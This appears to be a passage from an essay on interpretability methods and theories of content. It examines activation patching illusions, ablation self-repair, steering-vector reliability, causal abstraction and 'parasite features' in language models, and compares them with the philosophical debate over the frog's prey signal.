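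Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. The input $x$ produces three hidden activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The output comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron also contains $x$, but its output weight is zero. The second would affect the output if it were ever active, but its activation is always zero.

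Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Natural activations differ along the first neuron's axis but never along the second's. The patch moves the activation along $v$ until its projection on $v$ matches that of the activation for input 5, which changes the second neuron's activation as well as the first's. The activations go from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$.

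The output is exactly what it would be if this direction carried the input to the output. A probe would also detect the input along this direction, because the projection on $v$ is $x/\sqrt{2}$ for every input. The direction therefore passes the tests for both information and use. But its information comes from one neuron, which has no effect on the output, while its effect comes from another, which carries no information about the input. Agreement between probing and intervention is therefore weaker evidence for a label than it seems, at least when a researcher has searched for a direction that produces that agreement.

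Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. If a sentence says that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed some milk to somebody, the model fills in "Mary". Earlier research had traced this to attention heads. Some heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. A feedforward layer between them seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in that layer that made the model favour the wrong name when patched from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. They did the same in the residual stream just after the layer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead in logits. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

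| What the researchers patched | In the feedforward layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feedforward layer, most of the effect depended on a component that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer shifted the output slightly toward the correct name. In the residual stream, the three results were similar. The feedforward layer has plenty of room for disconnected components because it has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output.

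The researchers then replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, and the search found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random layer hasn't learned anything about names, so finding such a direction in a layer can't be evidence that the layer has learned about them.

The argument also applies to fact editing with ROME. Makelov and colleagues show that, in many layers, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention almost entirely fails without its disconnected part. This would explain an earlier finding that ROME can rewrite facts in layers that don't seem to store them. If editing one layer makes the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, that doesn't show that the layer stored the tower's location.

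Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search method, which several of them had developed. They apply the removal test to the third neuron of the copying network, which everyone agrees the network uses to copy its input. Changes in the direction $(0, -1, 2)$ don't affect the output, since $2 \cdot (-1) + 1 \cdot 2 = 0$, and the third neuron's axis lies partly along this direction. With that part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct answer. Wu and colleagues also report that the direction in GPT-2's feedforward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, against about 70 per cent in the residual stream, and they regard 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction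 to a single pair of facts, so it might mean only "give this answer".

The reply succeeds against the removal test, which can't show by itself that a direction is misleading. It is weaker against the results with random weights and with the whole layer, which don't rely on that test. Makelov and colleagues had also anticipated the point about the low rate of changed answers, noting that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that closes half the gap matters even if it rarely changes the top answer.

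A deeper disagreement is about what counts as a part of the network. Wu and colleagues point out that one can describe the copying network as computing $x - x + x$, where two routes cancel and a third remains. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the axes of the hidden layer can swap the suspicious direction with the third neuron. But they say that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from components that do different jobs. This is a reasonable ground for preferring their description, but it relies on evidence about the model other than the patch.

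Testing on new examples does not detect this problem. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with different names, places and wording, and patching still activated the dormant pathway. Patching the whole component and repeating the search on a network with random weights are better checks.

### One vehicle, several contents

The side effect of an overlap between two directions is easy to calculate. If $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ have length one and $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

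$$\phi_2^\top(h + a\phi_1) = \phi_2^\top h + a\cos\theta$$

If two directions overlap with $\cos\theta = 0.1$, amplifying the first to ten times its natural maximum shifts the activation along the second by about the first's natural maximum. If the two directions have similar scales, the experiment also intervenes on the second concept at full strength.

The RAVEL benchmark, which Hoang and colleagues used to choose some of their features, tests whether researchers can change one attribute without changing the others. They transfer part of a model's internal state from a prompt about Tokyo to a prompt about Paris. If they have isolated the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give the old answers about its language and continent. One method looks for the smallest sufficient set of features. In Gemma 2 2B, it selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 features, depending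 on the autoencoder. It therefore seems unlikely that the model has a single "country" feature that researchers could change alone, although the method doesn't guarantee that every selected feature is necessary.

RAVEL's standard conflicts with the idea that a change should spread to the inferences that follow from it. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, so a model that also changes the continent might be reasoning correctly. To distinguish entanglement from inference, a researcher needs to test an attribute that the new country gives no reason to change, such as whether the city has a river. If that attribute also changes, the vehicle probably represents more than the country. Harding's control condition calls for such checks, though she would look for the change in the activations as well as the answers.

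Sometimes no analysis of the available data can separate two contents. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in sentiment. If every pair also differs in topic, the autoencoder can recover only a mixture of the two. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, which look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet. A researcher who suspects that a "sentiment" direction also carries topic would have to find or write texts in which only one of the two varies.

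### When an ablation seems to do nothing

Ablation is a natural check on amplification, but the rest of the network can hide its effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the model's answer. Often another attention layer contributed more than before, and some feedforward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the answer's logit.

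Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single attention heads too, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit when they ablated the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

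Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation for a removed head to rescaling. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If the head's output points the same way as most other components, removing it shortens the stream, so the division leaves the other components larger.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the rest of the compensation after an ablation comes mostly from components that were already offsetting the ablated one, rather than from a backup that switches on when it fails. Suppose one component adds 10 to an answer's logit and a later component always subtracts 70 per cent of whatever the first one adds, leaving a net contribution of 3. Ablating the first component removes the 10, but it also removes the later component's subtraction of 7. The logit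 falls by only 3, although nothing has taken over the first component's job.

Under partial interventions, a backup should stay inactive until the signal falls far enough, whereas a counterweight's contribution should change linearly. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true. They altered, by varying amounts, the one or two neurons that carried about half of the judgement, and measured 81 later directions. Of these, 68 depended roughly linearly on the neurons, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three intervention strengths also predicted the results at other strengths fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. But it comes mainly from one task, and the researchers had selected directions associated with words about truth and falsity,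 so the share of counterweights may not be typical.

The same study explains why ablation often doesn't remove what a researcher wants to remove. It places any value $v$ of a unit on a scale

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is halfway between the unit's values on a statement and on its counterpart with the opposite truth value, and $\Delta$ is the counterpart's value minus the statement's own. The normal value is at $+1$, the counterpart's value is at $-1$, and a value with no information about truth is at 0. Suppose a neuron is at 5 for a true statement and at 3 for its false counterpart. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -4$ for the true statement, which is a strong signal that the statement is false. For the false statement, it gives $\lambda = +4$, which makes the correct signal four times as strong. Neither is a removal. A researcher who averaged the two results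 might find little effect and conclude that the model didn't use the neuron.

Information can also survive because the researcher removed only some of it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found features in GPT-2 small that each responded strongly to one name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Ablating one feature reduced the correct name's lead by about 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.73. Ablating fifteen together left the model correct on 98 per cent of prompts, but those fifteen accounted for only 31 per cent of the variance in the activations. The names may have been present in the rest, in which case the later layers did not need to restore them.

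If ablating a state doesn't change a network's output, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the state. The evidence is stronger if the ablation also doesn't change what later components do.

### Averages that hide failures

Steering that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. Tan and colleagues were the first to study this input by input, in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They made steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about behaviours and tested them on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B. Steering hardly changed some behaviours. For others, the vector moved the model in the intended direction on some questions and in the opposite direction on a significant share. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Braun and colleagues as further evidence that the effect can change, or even reverse, with the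 input and the wording of the prompt.

A vector can raise the probability of the intended answer on average while lowering it on some questions. If it raises the probability by 30 percentage points on 70 per cent of questions and lowers it by 20 points on the rest, the average gain is 15 points.

A reversal doesn't by itself show that the label is wrong, since the hidden neuron $H_3$ had opposite effects in different contexts while playing the same role. But Tan and colleagues found that reversals often occurred because a vector partly promoted a particular answer, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No". A vector that promotes "A" appears to work when "A" is the intended answer and to backfire when "B" is. Balancing the answers in the training questions didn't solve the problem, but a researcher can detect it by asking every question twice with the options swapped. A vector for a behaviour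 should promote the option that describes that behaviour, whichever letter it has.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering was similarly reliable for the same behaviour in both models, and takes this as a sign that reliability depends more on the dataset than on the model. It also reports that effects were weaker when the prompt contained instructions for or against the behaviour, and that vectors carried over best to new prompts when the model already tended to behave in the intended way. This limits what a successful experiment shows, because a vector for agreeableness that works mainly where the model was going to agree anyway may strengthen a tendency that other states produce.

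A unit's causes can also remain stable while its effects change. In Munigety's experiments, the attention head most responsible for copying the name restored 102 per cent of the gap between correct and corrupted runs, and still restored 96 per cent when the prompts were reworded. But although the name features still responded to their names on new kinds of prompt, ablating them had much less effect. So if a researcher confirms a label with both methods on one kind of text, only the evidence from information may support it on another kind.

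### Close to the output

A unit just before the output can do little except promote words. If a researcher adds $a \cdot v$ to the residual stream after the last layer, and we ignore the final normalisation, the logits change by

$$a\,W_U v$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The input doesn't appear in this expression, so the change is the same in every context. Elsewhere in a network, an effect that stays constant across contexts is a modest point in favour of a label. Here it is guaranteed, and a direction that raises the score of "cat" will do so whether the text is about pets or tax law.

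Generated text can make the effect of amplification look more impressive than it is. Once the model has written "cat", it processes that word as part of its input, and its earlier layers can supply associations such as claws and whiskers. A paragraph that shows an understanding of cats may therefore result entirely from that first word. A researcher can test this by inserting "cat" at the same place in the unmodified model's answer and letting the model continue. If the two texts are equally rich, amplification has contributed only the word.

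She can also separate a unit's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when she holds every later component at its original value, and the total effect is the change when she lets those components respond. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while nearly all of the last layers' effect was direct. If amplifying a unit has the same effect either way, the later components' responses made no difference to the output. Such a unit might still represent something about the next word, as output features seem to, but it would be a poor candidate for the concept *cat* because no further inference in the network depends on it.

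### Three kinds of causal claim

Many of these errors come from using evidence for one kind of claim to support another. Joshi and colleagues sort the claims using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level covers associations, such as whether an activation predicts that a model will refuse a request. The next covers interventions, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The highest covers counterfactuals, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it into complying. Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one.

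Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, researchers who used patching claimed that a component "encodes" something or that they had found "the" circuit for a behaviour. Patching can show that a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that it is necessary or the only one that would do. Similarly, steering towards honesty lets researchers control honest behaviour, but saying that the model *represents* honesty means that some internal variable plays this role in the model's own computation. For that claim, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the steering direction works in new settings, leaves other behaviour alone and combines sensibly with the rest of the model's processing.

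They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in practice. This seems too pessimistic for neural networks, since a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. McGrath and colleagues note that, unlike most scientists, neural network researchers know the entire causal system and can repeat any experiment. But these researchers often lack a reason to think that a particular change to the activations amounts to changing honesty and nothing else.

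The hierarchy also doesn't explain what makes a state represent something. For the four-neuron matching network, one can calculate the result of every possible intervention on every input, so no causal question about it remains open. But one still needs a theory of content to decide which of those results bear on what $H_3$ represents.

### Controls

A researcher who wants to use a change in output as evidence about content can guard against most of these errors with a few additional experiments:

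- Add random directions of the same length at the same place. If the proposed direction has a larger effect than 99 random ones, chance would produce that result about once in a hundred attempts. This is a low bar, because a random direction rarely matches anything the network uses. For a "cat" direction, "dog" is a more demanding comparison.
- Try a range of strengths, including some that the unit reaches on real inputs, and report where the effect begins and whether it ever reverses.
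- Use activations from real inputs where possible, and compare patching the chosen direction with patching the whole component.
- Ablate the unit as well as amplifying it. State which value replaced the original, and check whether later components changed in response.
- Test contexts that played no part in choosing the unit or the strength. Some should be contexts in which the label predicts no change, or a change in the opposite direction, and the report should give the spread of results as well as the average.

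## Can an intervention single out one content?

More than one content may fit the results even if a unit passes all these controls, meaning that its effect is real, the effect appears at ordinary strengths, and later parts of the network depend on it. The standard example in philosophy is the frog's prey signal, which means food on Millikan's theory.

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that certain fibres running from the frog's eye to its midbrain respond best to a small dark object moving across the scene. Other biologists showed that the midbrain uses such signals to catch prey. A frog that has lost the relevant region, the optic tectum, ignores prey. A weak current at one point in a toad's tectum makes the toad turn as if it had seen prey in the corresponding direction. In 1973 David Ingle reported that frogs whose optic fibres had regrown into the tectum on the wrong side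 of the brain snapped at the mirror image of the prey's position. There is such good evidence of use for few units in artificial networks.

Philosophers still dispute whether the signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Karen Neander defended "small dark moving thing", because detecting such things is the function of the frog's visual system. Fodor argued that evolution can't settle the question. If nearly every small dark moving thing in the frog's habitat is a fly, a mechanism for catching one is also a mechanism for catching the other. Everyone in the dispute accepts that a frog will also snap at a lead pellet, which is a mistake if the signal means "fly" or "food" but not if it means "small dark moving thing". Stimulating the tectum again would only produce more snapping, which we would expect whichever of the three contents the signal has.

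Part of the problem is that the frog does little with the signal. It turns and snaps, and treats a fly and a pellet alike until one is in its mouth. A language model uses its states in many more ways, so a researcher has more to test.

### Cats, pets and the word "cat"

If amplifying a unit makes a model write about cats, the unit might represent cats, pets or the word "cat". These contents predict different results in other experiments:

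| Experiment | If it represents cats | If it represents pets | If it represents the word "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify it in a story about a family's parrot | A cat joins or replaces the parrot | Little changes, because the parrot is already a pet | The word appears, perhaps in "catalogue" or a name |
| Amplify it in a story about an unnamed forest animal | The animal gets whiskers and claws | The animal gets an owner | The word appears, but the animal needn't change |
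| Amplify it in a French text | The model writes "chat" | The model writes about pets of any kind | The model writes "cat", or nothing changes |
| Ablate it while the model answers questions about "a Siamese" | Answers about its body and habits get worse | Answers about its owner get worse | Nothing changes |

The parrot story and the Siamese question are useful because the label "pet" predicts almost no effect in the first, and the word "cat" doesn't occur in the second. No single row is decisive, since a model can easily move between the concept and the word, but a unit that matched the "cat" prediction in all four rows would be a poor candidate for the other two contents.

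The unit would still be a candidate for some other contents, such as "cat or lynx". Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that no available experiment can distinguish an equivalence class. They compare the problem to making first contact with speakers of an unknown language. A word that seems to mean "cold" might refer to temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical, and the visitor can narrow down its meaning only by finding situations where one of these is present without the others. A story about a forest with a lynx in it would narrow down the unit's content in the same way.

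More trials of the same experiment don't help if the experiment is the wrong one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, proved a version of this for claims about a network's mechanism. If a researcher accepts a probability $\alpha$ of wrongly asserting such a claim, the number of trials she needs is on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where $D^*$ is the information per trial, under the best design available to her, that separates the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, she needs about 300 trials. If $D^*$ is zero, no number is enough. The theorem is about mechanisms and not contents, but the same limit plainly applies when two contents predict the same result for every intervention she can perform.

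### Running and translating

A table of four experiments shows only part of a unit's role. Causal abstraction is the most exact way to describe the whole role. Geiger and colleagues begin with causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from other variables. Running the model means computing all the values in order, and intervening means replacing a variable's rule, most simply with a constant. A neural network and the algorithm a researcher thinks it uses are both causal models, though the network has a very large number of variables and the algorithm has only a few.

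Take the matching network's task of judging whether two pairs show the same relation. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, while pigeons and other primates haven't shown that they can. The obvious algorithm has four inputs, two intermediate variables and an answer:

$$B_1 = \text{same}(A_1, A_2), \quad B_2 = \text{same}(A_3, A_4), \quad C = \text{same}(B_1, B_2)$$

Here "same" gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. To compare this algorithm $H$ with a network $L$, a researcher needs a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The network and the algorithm match if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

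$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

On the left, she intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, she translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same state. Suppose both pairs are "same" and she patches in the network's state for a second pair whose members differ. In the algorithm, $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is now 0, so $C$ is 0 and the network must answer "no".

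In the strictest version, each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to its own group of neurons, as $B_2$ does to $H_3$ and $H_4$ in the matching network. Geiger and colleagues found no such groups in a network trained on this task, but they found a match after rotating the axes of a hidden layer. They therefore let researchers re-describe the network's states before grouping them, as long as the re-description is one-to-one and so neither loses nor adds information.

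An early version of their paper turned this into a principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", which echoes Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Under this principle, a system performs a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system. In the revised version, a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted re-descriptions, such as rotations or all linear maps.

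This gives a use theorist much of what she wants. If the inputs already stand for faces and the output for "yes" or "no", then $B_2$'s place in the algorithm gives it the content that the two faces have the same expression. Whatever in the network corresponds to $B_2$ inherits that content. But this depends on the correspondence being sound, and Geiger and colleagues give an example in which it looks suspicious.

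### A rival with the same answers

Their rival model, $M^*$, has the same inputs and output but different variables in between:

$$D_1 = \text{same}(A_1, A_2), \quad D_2 = \text{same}(\text{same}(A_1, A_2), \text{same}(A_3, A_4)), \quad C = D_2$$

$D_2$ computes the whole answer in one step and $C$ copies it. $D_1$ has no effect on anything, and no variable is reserved for the second pair. Yet $M^*$ gives the right answer every time:

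| First pair | Second pair | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | Answer $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same | Different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher can also use the table to find $B_2$ in the rival. $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal exactly when the second pair is "same", so the researcher can define $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = \text{same}(D_1, D_2)$. This re-description is one-to-one. If it is permitted, $M^*$ implements the original algorithm and has a state that stands for the sameness of the second pair.

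The intervention this requires makes it suspicious. When both pairs are "same", setting $B_1$ to 0 in the original algorithm changes the answer from 1 to 0. Setting $D_1$ to 0 in the rival leaves the answer at 1, because nothing else depends on $D_1$. To imitate the original, the researcher has to set $D_1$ to 0 and also rewire the circuit so that $D_2$ is 1 when $A_3$ and $A_4$ differ, which goes well beyond changing an activation.

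An ordinary patching experiment would therefore tell these two models apart, although no test of their answers could. He, Wu and colleagues describe a similar pair, a recurrent network and a simple chain whose outputs follow the same probabilities at a given delay. A researcher who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay gets no evidence about which of the two they have, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Ordinary training also produces such differences. In two runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed, the smallest set of attention heads sufficient to carry the answer to a task contained one head in one run (99 per cent accuracy) and five in the other (97 per cent).

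### Any algorithm, any network

The rival needs only a small re-description. But if researchers may use any one-to-one re-description, however complicated, causal abstraction no longer distinguishes between algorithms at all. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* under five assumptions: the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can; no two inputs produce the same state in any layer; in every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it; the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order; and the network solves the task. Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task can be mapped onto the network so that the two agree perfectly under every patch taken from real inputs.

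Such a map could work roughly as follows. Every input leaves the network in a distinct state, so the map can label each state with the input that produced it and the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. A patch then combines the value from one input with the identity of another. When the two values differ, no real input produces that combination, so whoever builds the map can assign it to any unused state of the network, including one that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map is then a lookup table, and the network contributes little more than a supply of states that lead to each answer.

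Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps to test whether they could be found in practice. They measured how often the network gave the algorithm's answer after a new patch. For a small network trained on the same-relation task, rotations worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third. Flexible nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in all three, so whether the relation seemed to be stored early depended on the choice of map. With the most flexible maps, even untrained networks with random weights gave the algorithm's answer over 80 per cent of the time.

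The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tried to match Pythia models to an algorithm that tracks the order in which names appear, on a task where the model has to name the person who receives something. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, and those with 31 and 70 million didn't. The nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to all of them, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. A powerful map, like a powerful probe on Othello, can itself do the task that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

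The attempt failed for an algorithm that stores the whole first object before comparing anything. It stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible maps weren't flexible enough. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign of how contorted the maps guaranteed by the theorem must be.

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers had encountered this problem before there were networks to test. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary object such as a rock is in a different physical state at each moment. If a simple machine alternates between states X and Y, we can define X as the rock's first or third state and Y as its second or fourth, and by that definition the rock has run the machine's program. The "or" makes the mapping fit, much as an "or" in the disjunction problem makes a state's content fit its causes. John Searle made a similar point in 1992 when he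 said that the wall behind him had some pattern of molecular movements with the structure of a word-processing program.

Most philosophers replied that the rock matches only one sequence of states, whereas a real computer would also have responded correctly to other inputs. Chalmers excluded the rock by also requiring that each of the several parts of a computation's state correspond to a part of the physical system, and that the causal relations among the parts match.

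As Geiger and colleagues point out, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a stronger triviality argument, because its maps meet demands of this kind. The network and the algorithm would give matching results under interventions, and the algorithm has separate variables that a researcher can change one at a time. So a use theorist can't avoid the problem just by requiring the right causal structure. If every network that solves a task has the causal structure of every algorithm that solves it, then finding a state with the causal role of "the second pair is the same" is no evidence that the network represents the second pair as the same.

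### Allowing only linear maps

One reply is to forbid the complicated maps. Most research on language models already looks only for linear structure, and some of Sutter and colleagues' results support doing so. As the largest Pythia model trained, the success of linear maps on the names task followed the model's own accuracy fairly closely, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. The restriction also makes sense on a use-based theory, because a later layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs and so can read a linear feature directly.

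Some networks store information nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a vector encoded the symbol, and the vector's size encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. A search restricted to linear maps would miss variables stored this way, although Geiger and colleagues know of none in a pretrained large language model.

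The restriction is also too weak. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps can find variables a network doesn't have. Its main example is a rule no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the man next to the counter is" and "the woman next to the counter are".

A two-number version shows the trick. Let $g$ be $-1$ for a man and $+1$ for a woman, and let $n$ be $-1$ for a singular subject and $+1$ for a plural one. The network chooses its verb from $n$ alone. Now re-describe the state with

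$$u = g, \qquad w = n - g$$

This is linear and one-to-one, and $u$ is the subject's gender. For "the man", $u = -1$ and $w = -1 - (-1) = 0$. Suppose a researcher patches in $u = 1$ from "the woman" and leaves $w$ at 0. Translating back gives $g = 1$ and $n = w + g = 1$, so the network outputs "are". The patch changed the number as well as the gender, because $n$ must change with $g$ when $w$ is held fixed. The result therefore doesn't show that gender controls the verb, though it may seem to.

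Sutter, Yao and colleagues call a variable like $u$ a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. It resembles the dormant routes that Makelov and colleagues found, except that the network may use both directions all the time for other purposes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs are separated cleanly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they made a billion-parameter model appear to follow the gender rule on new test sentences.

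Arithmetic is a more worrying example than the gender rule, which nobody would propose in earnest. To add 27 and 64, one adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1. A standard benchmark for interpretability methods lists the carried 1 as a plausible variable inside a language model. Patching in its value from "18 + 11", where nothing is carried, should turn 91 into 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations did not reliably produce this change, but the slightly more flexible map did. Yet when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They could also use the same information about carrying to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense if the model uses those dimensions to carry.

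As a further check, the researchers moved the network's state to many points in the two dimensions, recorded the output at each, and compared these points with where real inputs lie. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones. For the parasites, all the real inputs lay in a region where the output did not change, and only patched states reached the regions where it did. A consumer theorist has a principled reason to care about this difference, because the values that a parasite takes on real inputs never had the effects that would give it its supposed content.

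### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Another reply is that a role should generalize beyond the examples used to find it, which lookup tables usually don't do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues' nonlinear map failed when they tested it on names it hadn't been trained on.

Geiger and colleagues use the example of a child to explain what success would mean. The child can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, and she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she has a general variable for sameness, she should be able to do the task with shapes and arrows without further teaching. If she fails, the state that seemed to represent sameness represented at most sameness among the things in the original test, so testing new inputs can narrow down what a state represents.

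Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables found by intervention are useful in this way. They wanted to predict when Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and another is the names task. To judge an answer to a new prompt, they took the relevant variable's value from that prompt and patched it into prompts the model had already answered correctly. If the model then gave the answers the algorithm predicts, they counted the new prompt as probably correct too. The table gives the chance that each method scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would get 0.5:

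| Method | Prices, familiar prompts | Prices, new currency format | Names, familiar prompts | Names from another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| A probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Patching the causal variable | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

On familiar price questions, the probe was the best of the three. When the currency changed, the probe did little better than guessing, while the patching method lost only about 0.05. Patching did best on eight of the ten kinds of changed prompt. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to find the variables, so this is evidence that linear maps often find something the model relies on.

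Prediction isn't a complete test of a role, though. Some states in early layers passed the patching tests almost perfectly but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Parasite features also worked on held-out sentences and sums, but these were new examples of the same kind, which are a much weaker test than a new currency or a new alphabet.

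Prediction also cannot decide between two contents that agree about the new inputs, and for the frog it may even favour the wrong sort of content. Someone who wants to predict what a frog will snap at should choose "small dark moving thing", because "fly" leads to the wrong prediction that the frog will ignore the pellet. Always choosing the content that best predicts behaviour brings back the disjunction problem.

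### Vehicles that belong to the system

Geiger and colleagues suggest that good generalisation depends on finding vehicles "native to how the system works". In the rival model, the researcher combines $D_1$ and $D_2$ from outside. The combination isn't native, because no rule in the model takes it as input.

This seems right, but it is hard to turn into a test. Requiring a single neuron is too strict, since the trained network needed a rotation, and requiring only linearity is too lenient, since the parasites are linear too. Philosophers have sometimes appealed to "natural" properties here, but this mostly renames the difficulty. Agreement under interventions doesn't supply the missing condition either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match between two models needn't show where in the lower-level model each variable is represented, and *Tracking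 Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps may connect the same two models.

For a use theorist, the best criterion is probably that a vehicle is native if its consumers, the later parts of the network, respond to its ordinary values in the way its content requires. Ablating the state and mapping where real inputs lie both provide evidence on this, and the supposed carry variable fails both tests. Researchers can use this criterion to reject many false vehicles, but not to choose between "fly" and "food", because the frog's tectum is a native vehicle on either reading.

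### Content relative to a purpose

Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition. Even a contorted map gives a researcher control over the network, and they see no reason to deny that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they think some true claims of this kind explain nothing. Whether a map is good enough depends on what a researcher wants to explain, and so do claims about representation. Baker and colleagues take a similar view of the word "representation" in general. They distinguish stricter and looser concepts but don't consider the stricter ones more correct, because each suits a different kind of research.

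In the frog's case, "small dark moving thing" answers a question about how its visual system sorts stimuli, and "food" answers a question about why snapping at such things keeps frogs alive. Both answers can be true, and once someone has chosen the question, which content answers it is an empirical matter. The same goes for a unit in a language model that promotes "whiskers" in some contexts and "owner" in others.

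A network might follow the same-relation algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different faces as the same. The network then perfectly implements a second algorithm, whose middle variable means "same, or this particular pair". By the exact standard of causal abstraction, this second algorithm is the better match, and the network has made no error. To say that the network misrepresents the two faces, as seems natural, one must prefer the algorithm that matches the network less closely.

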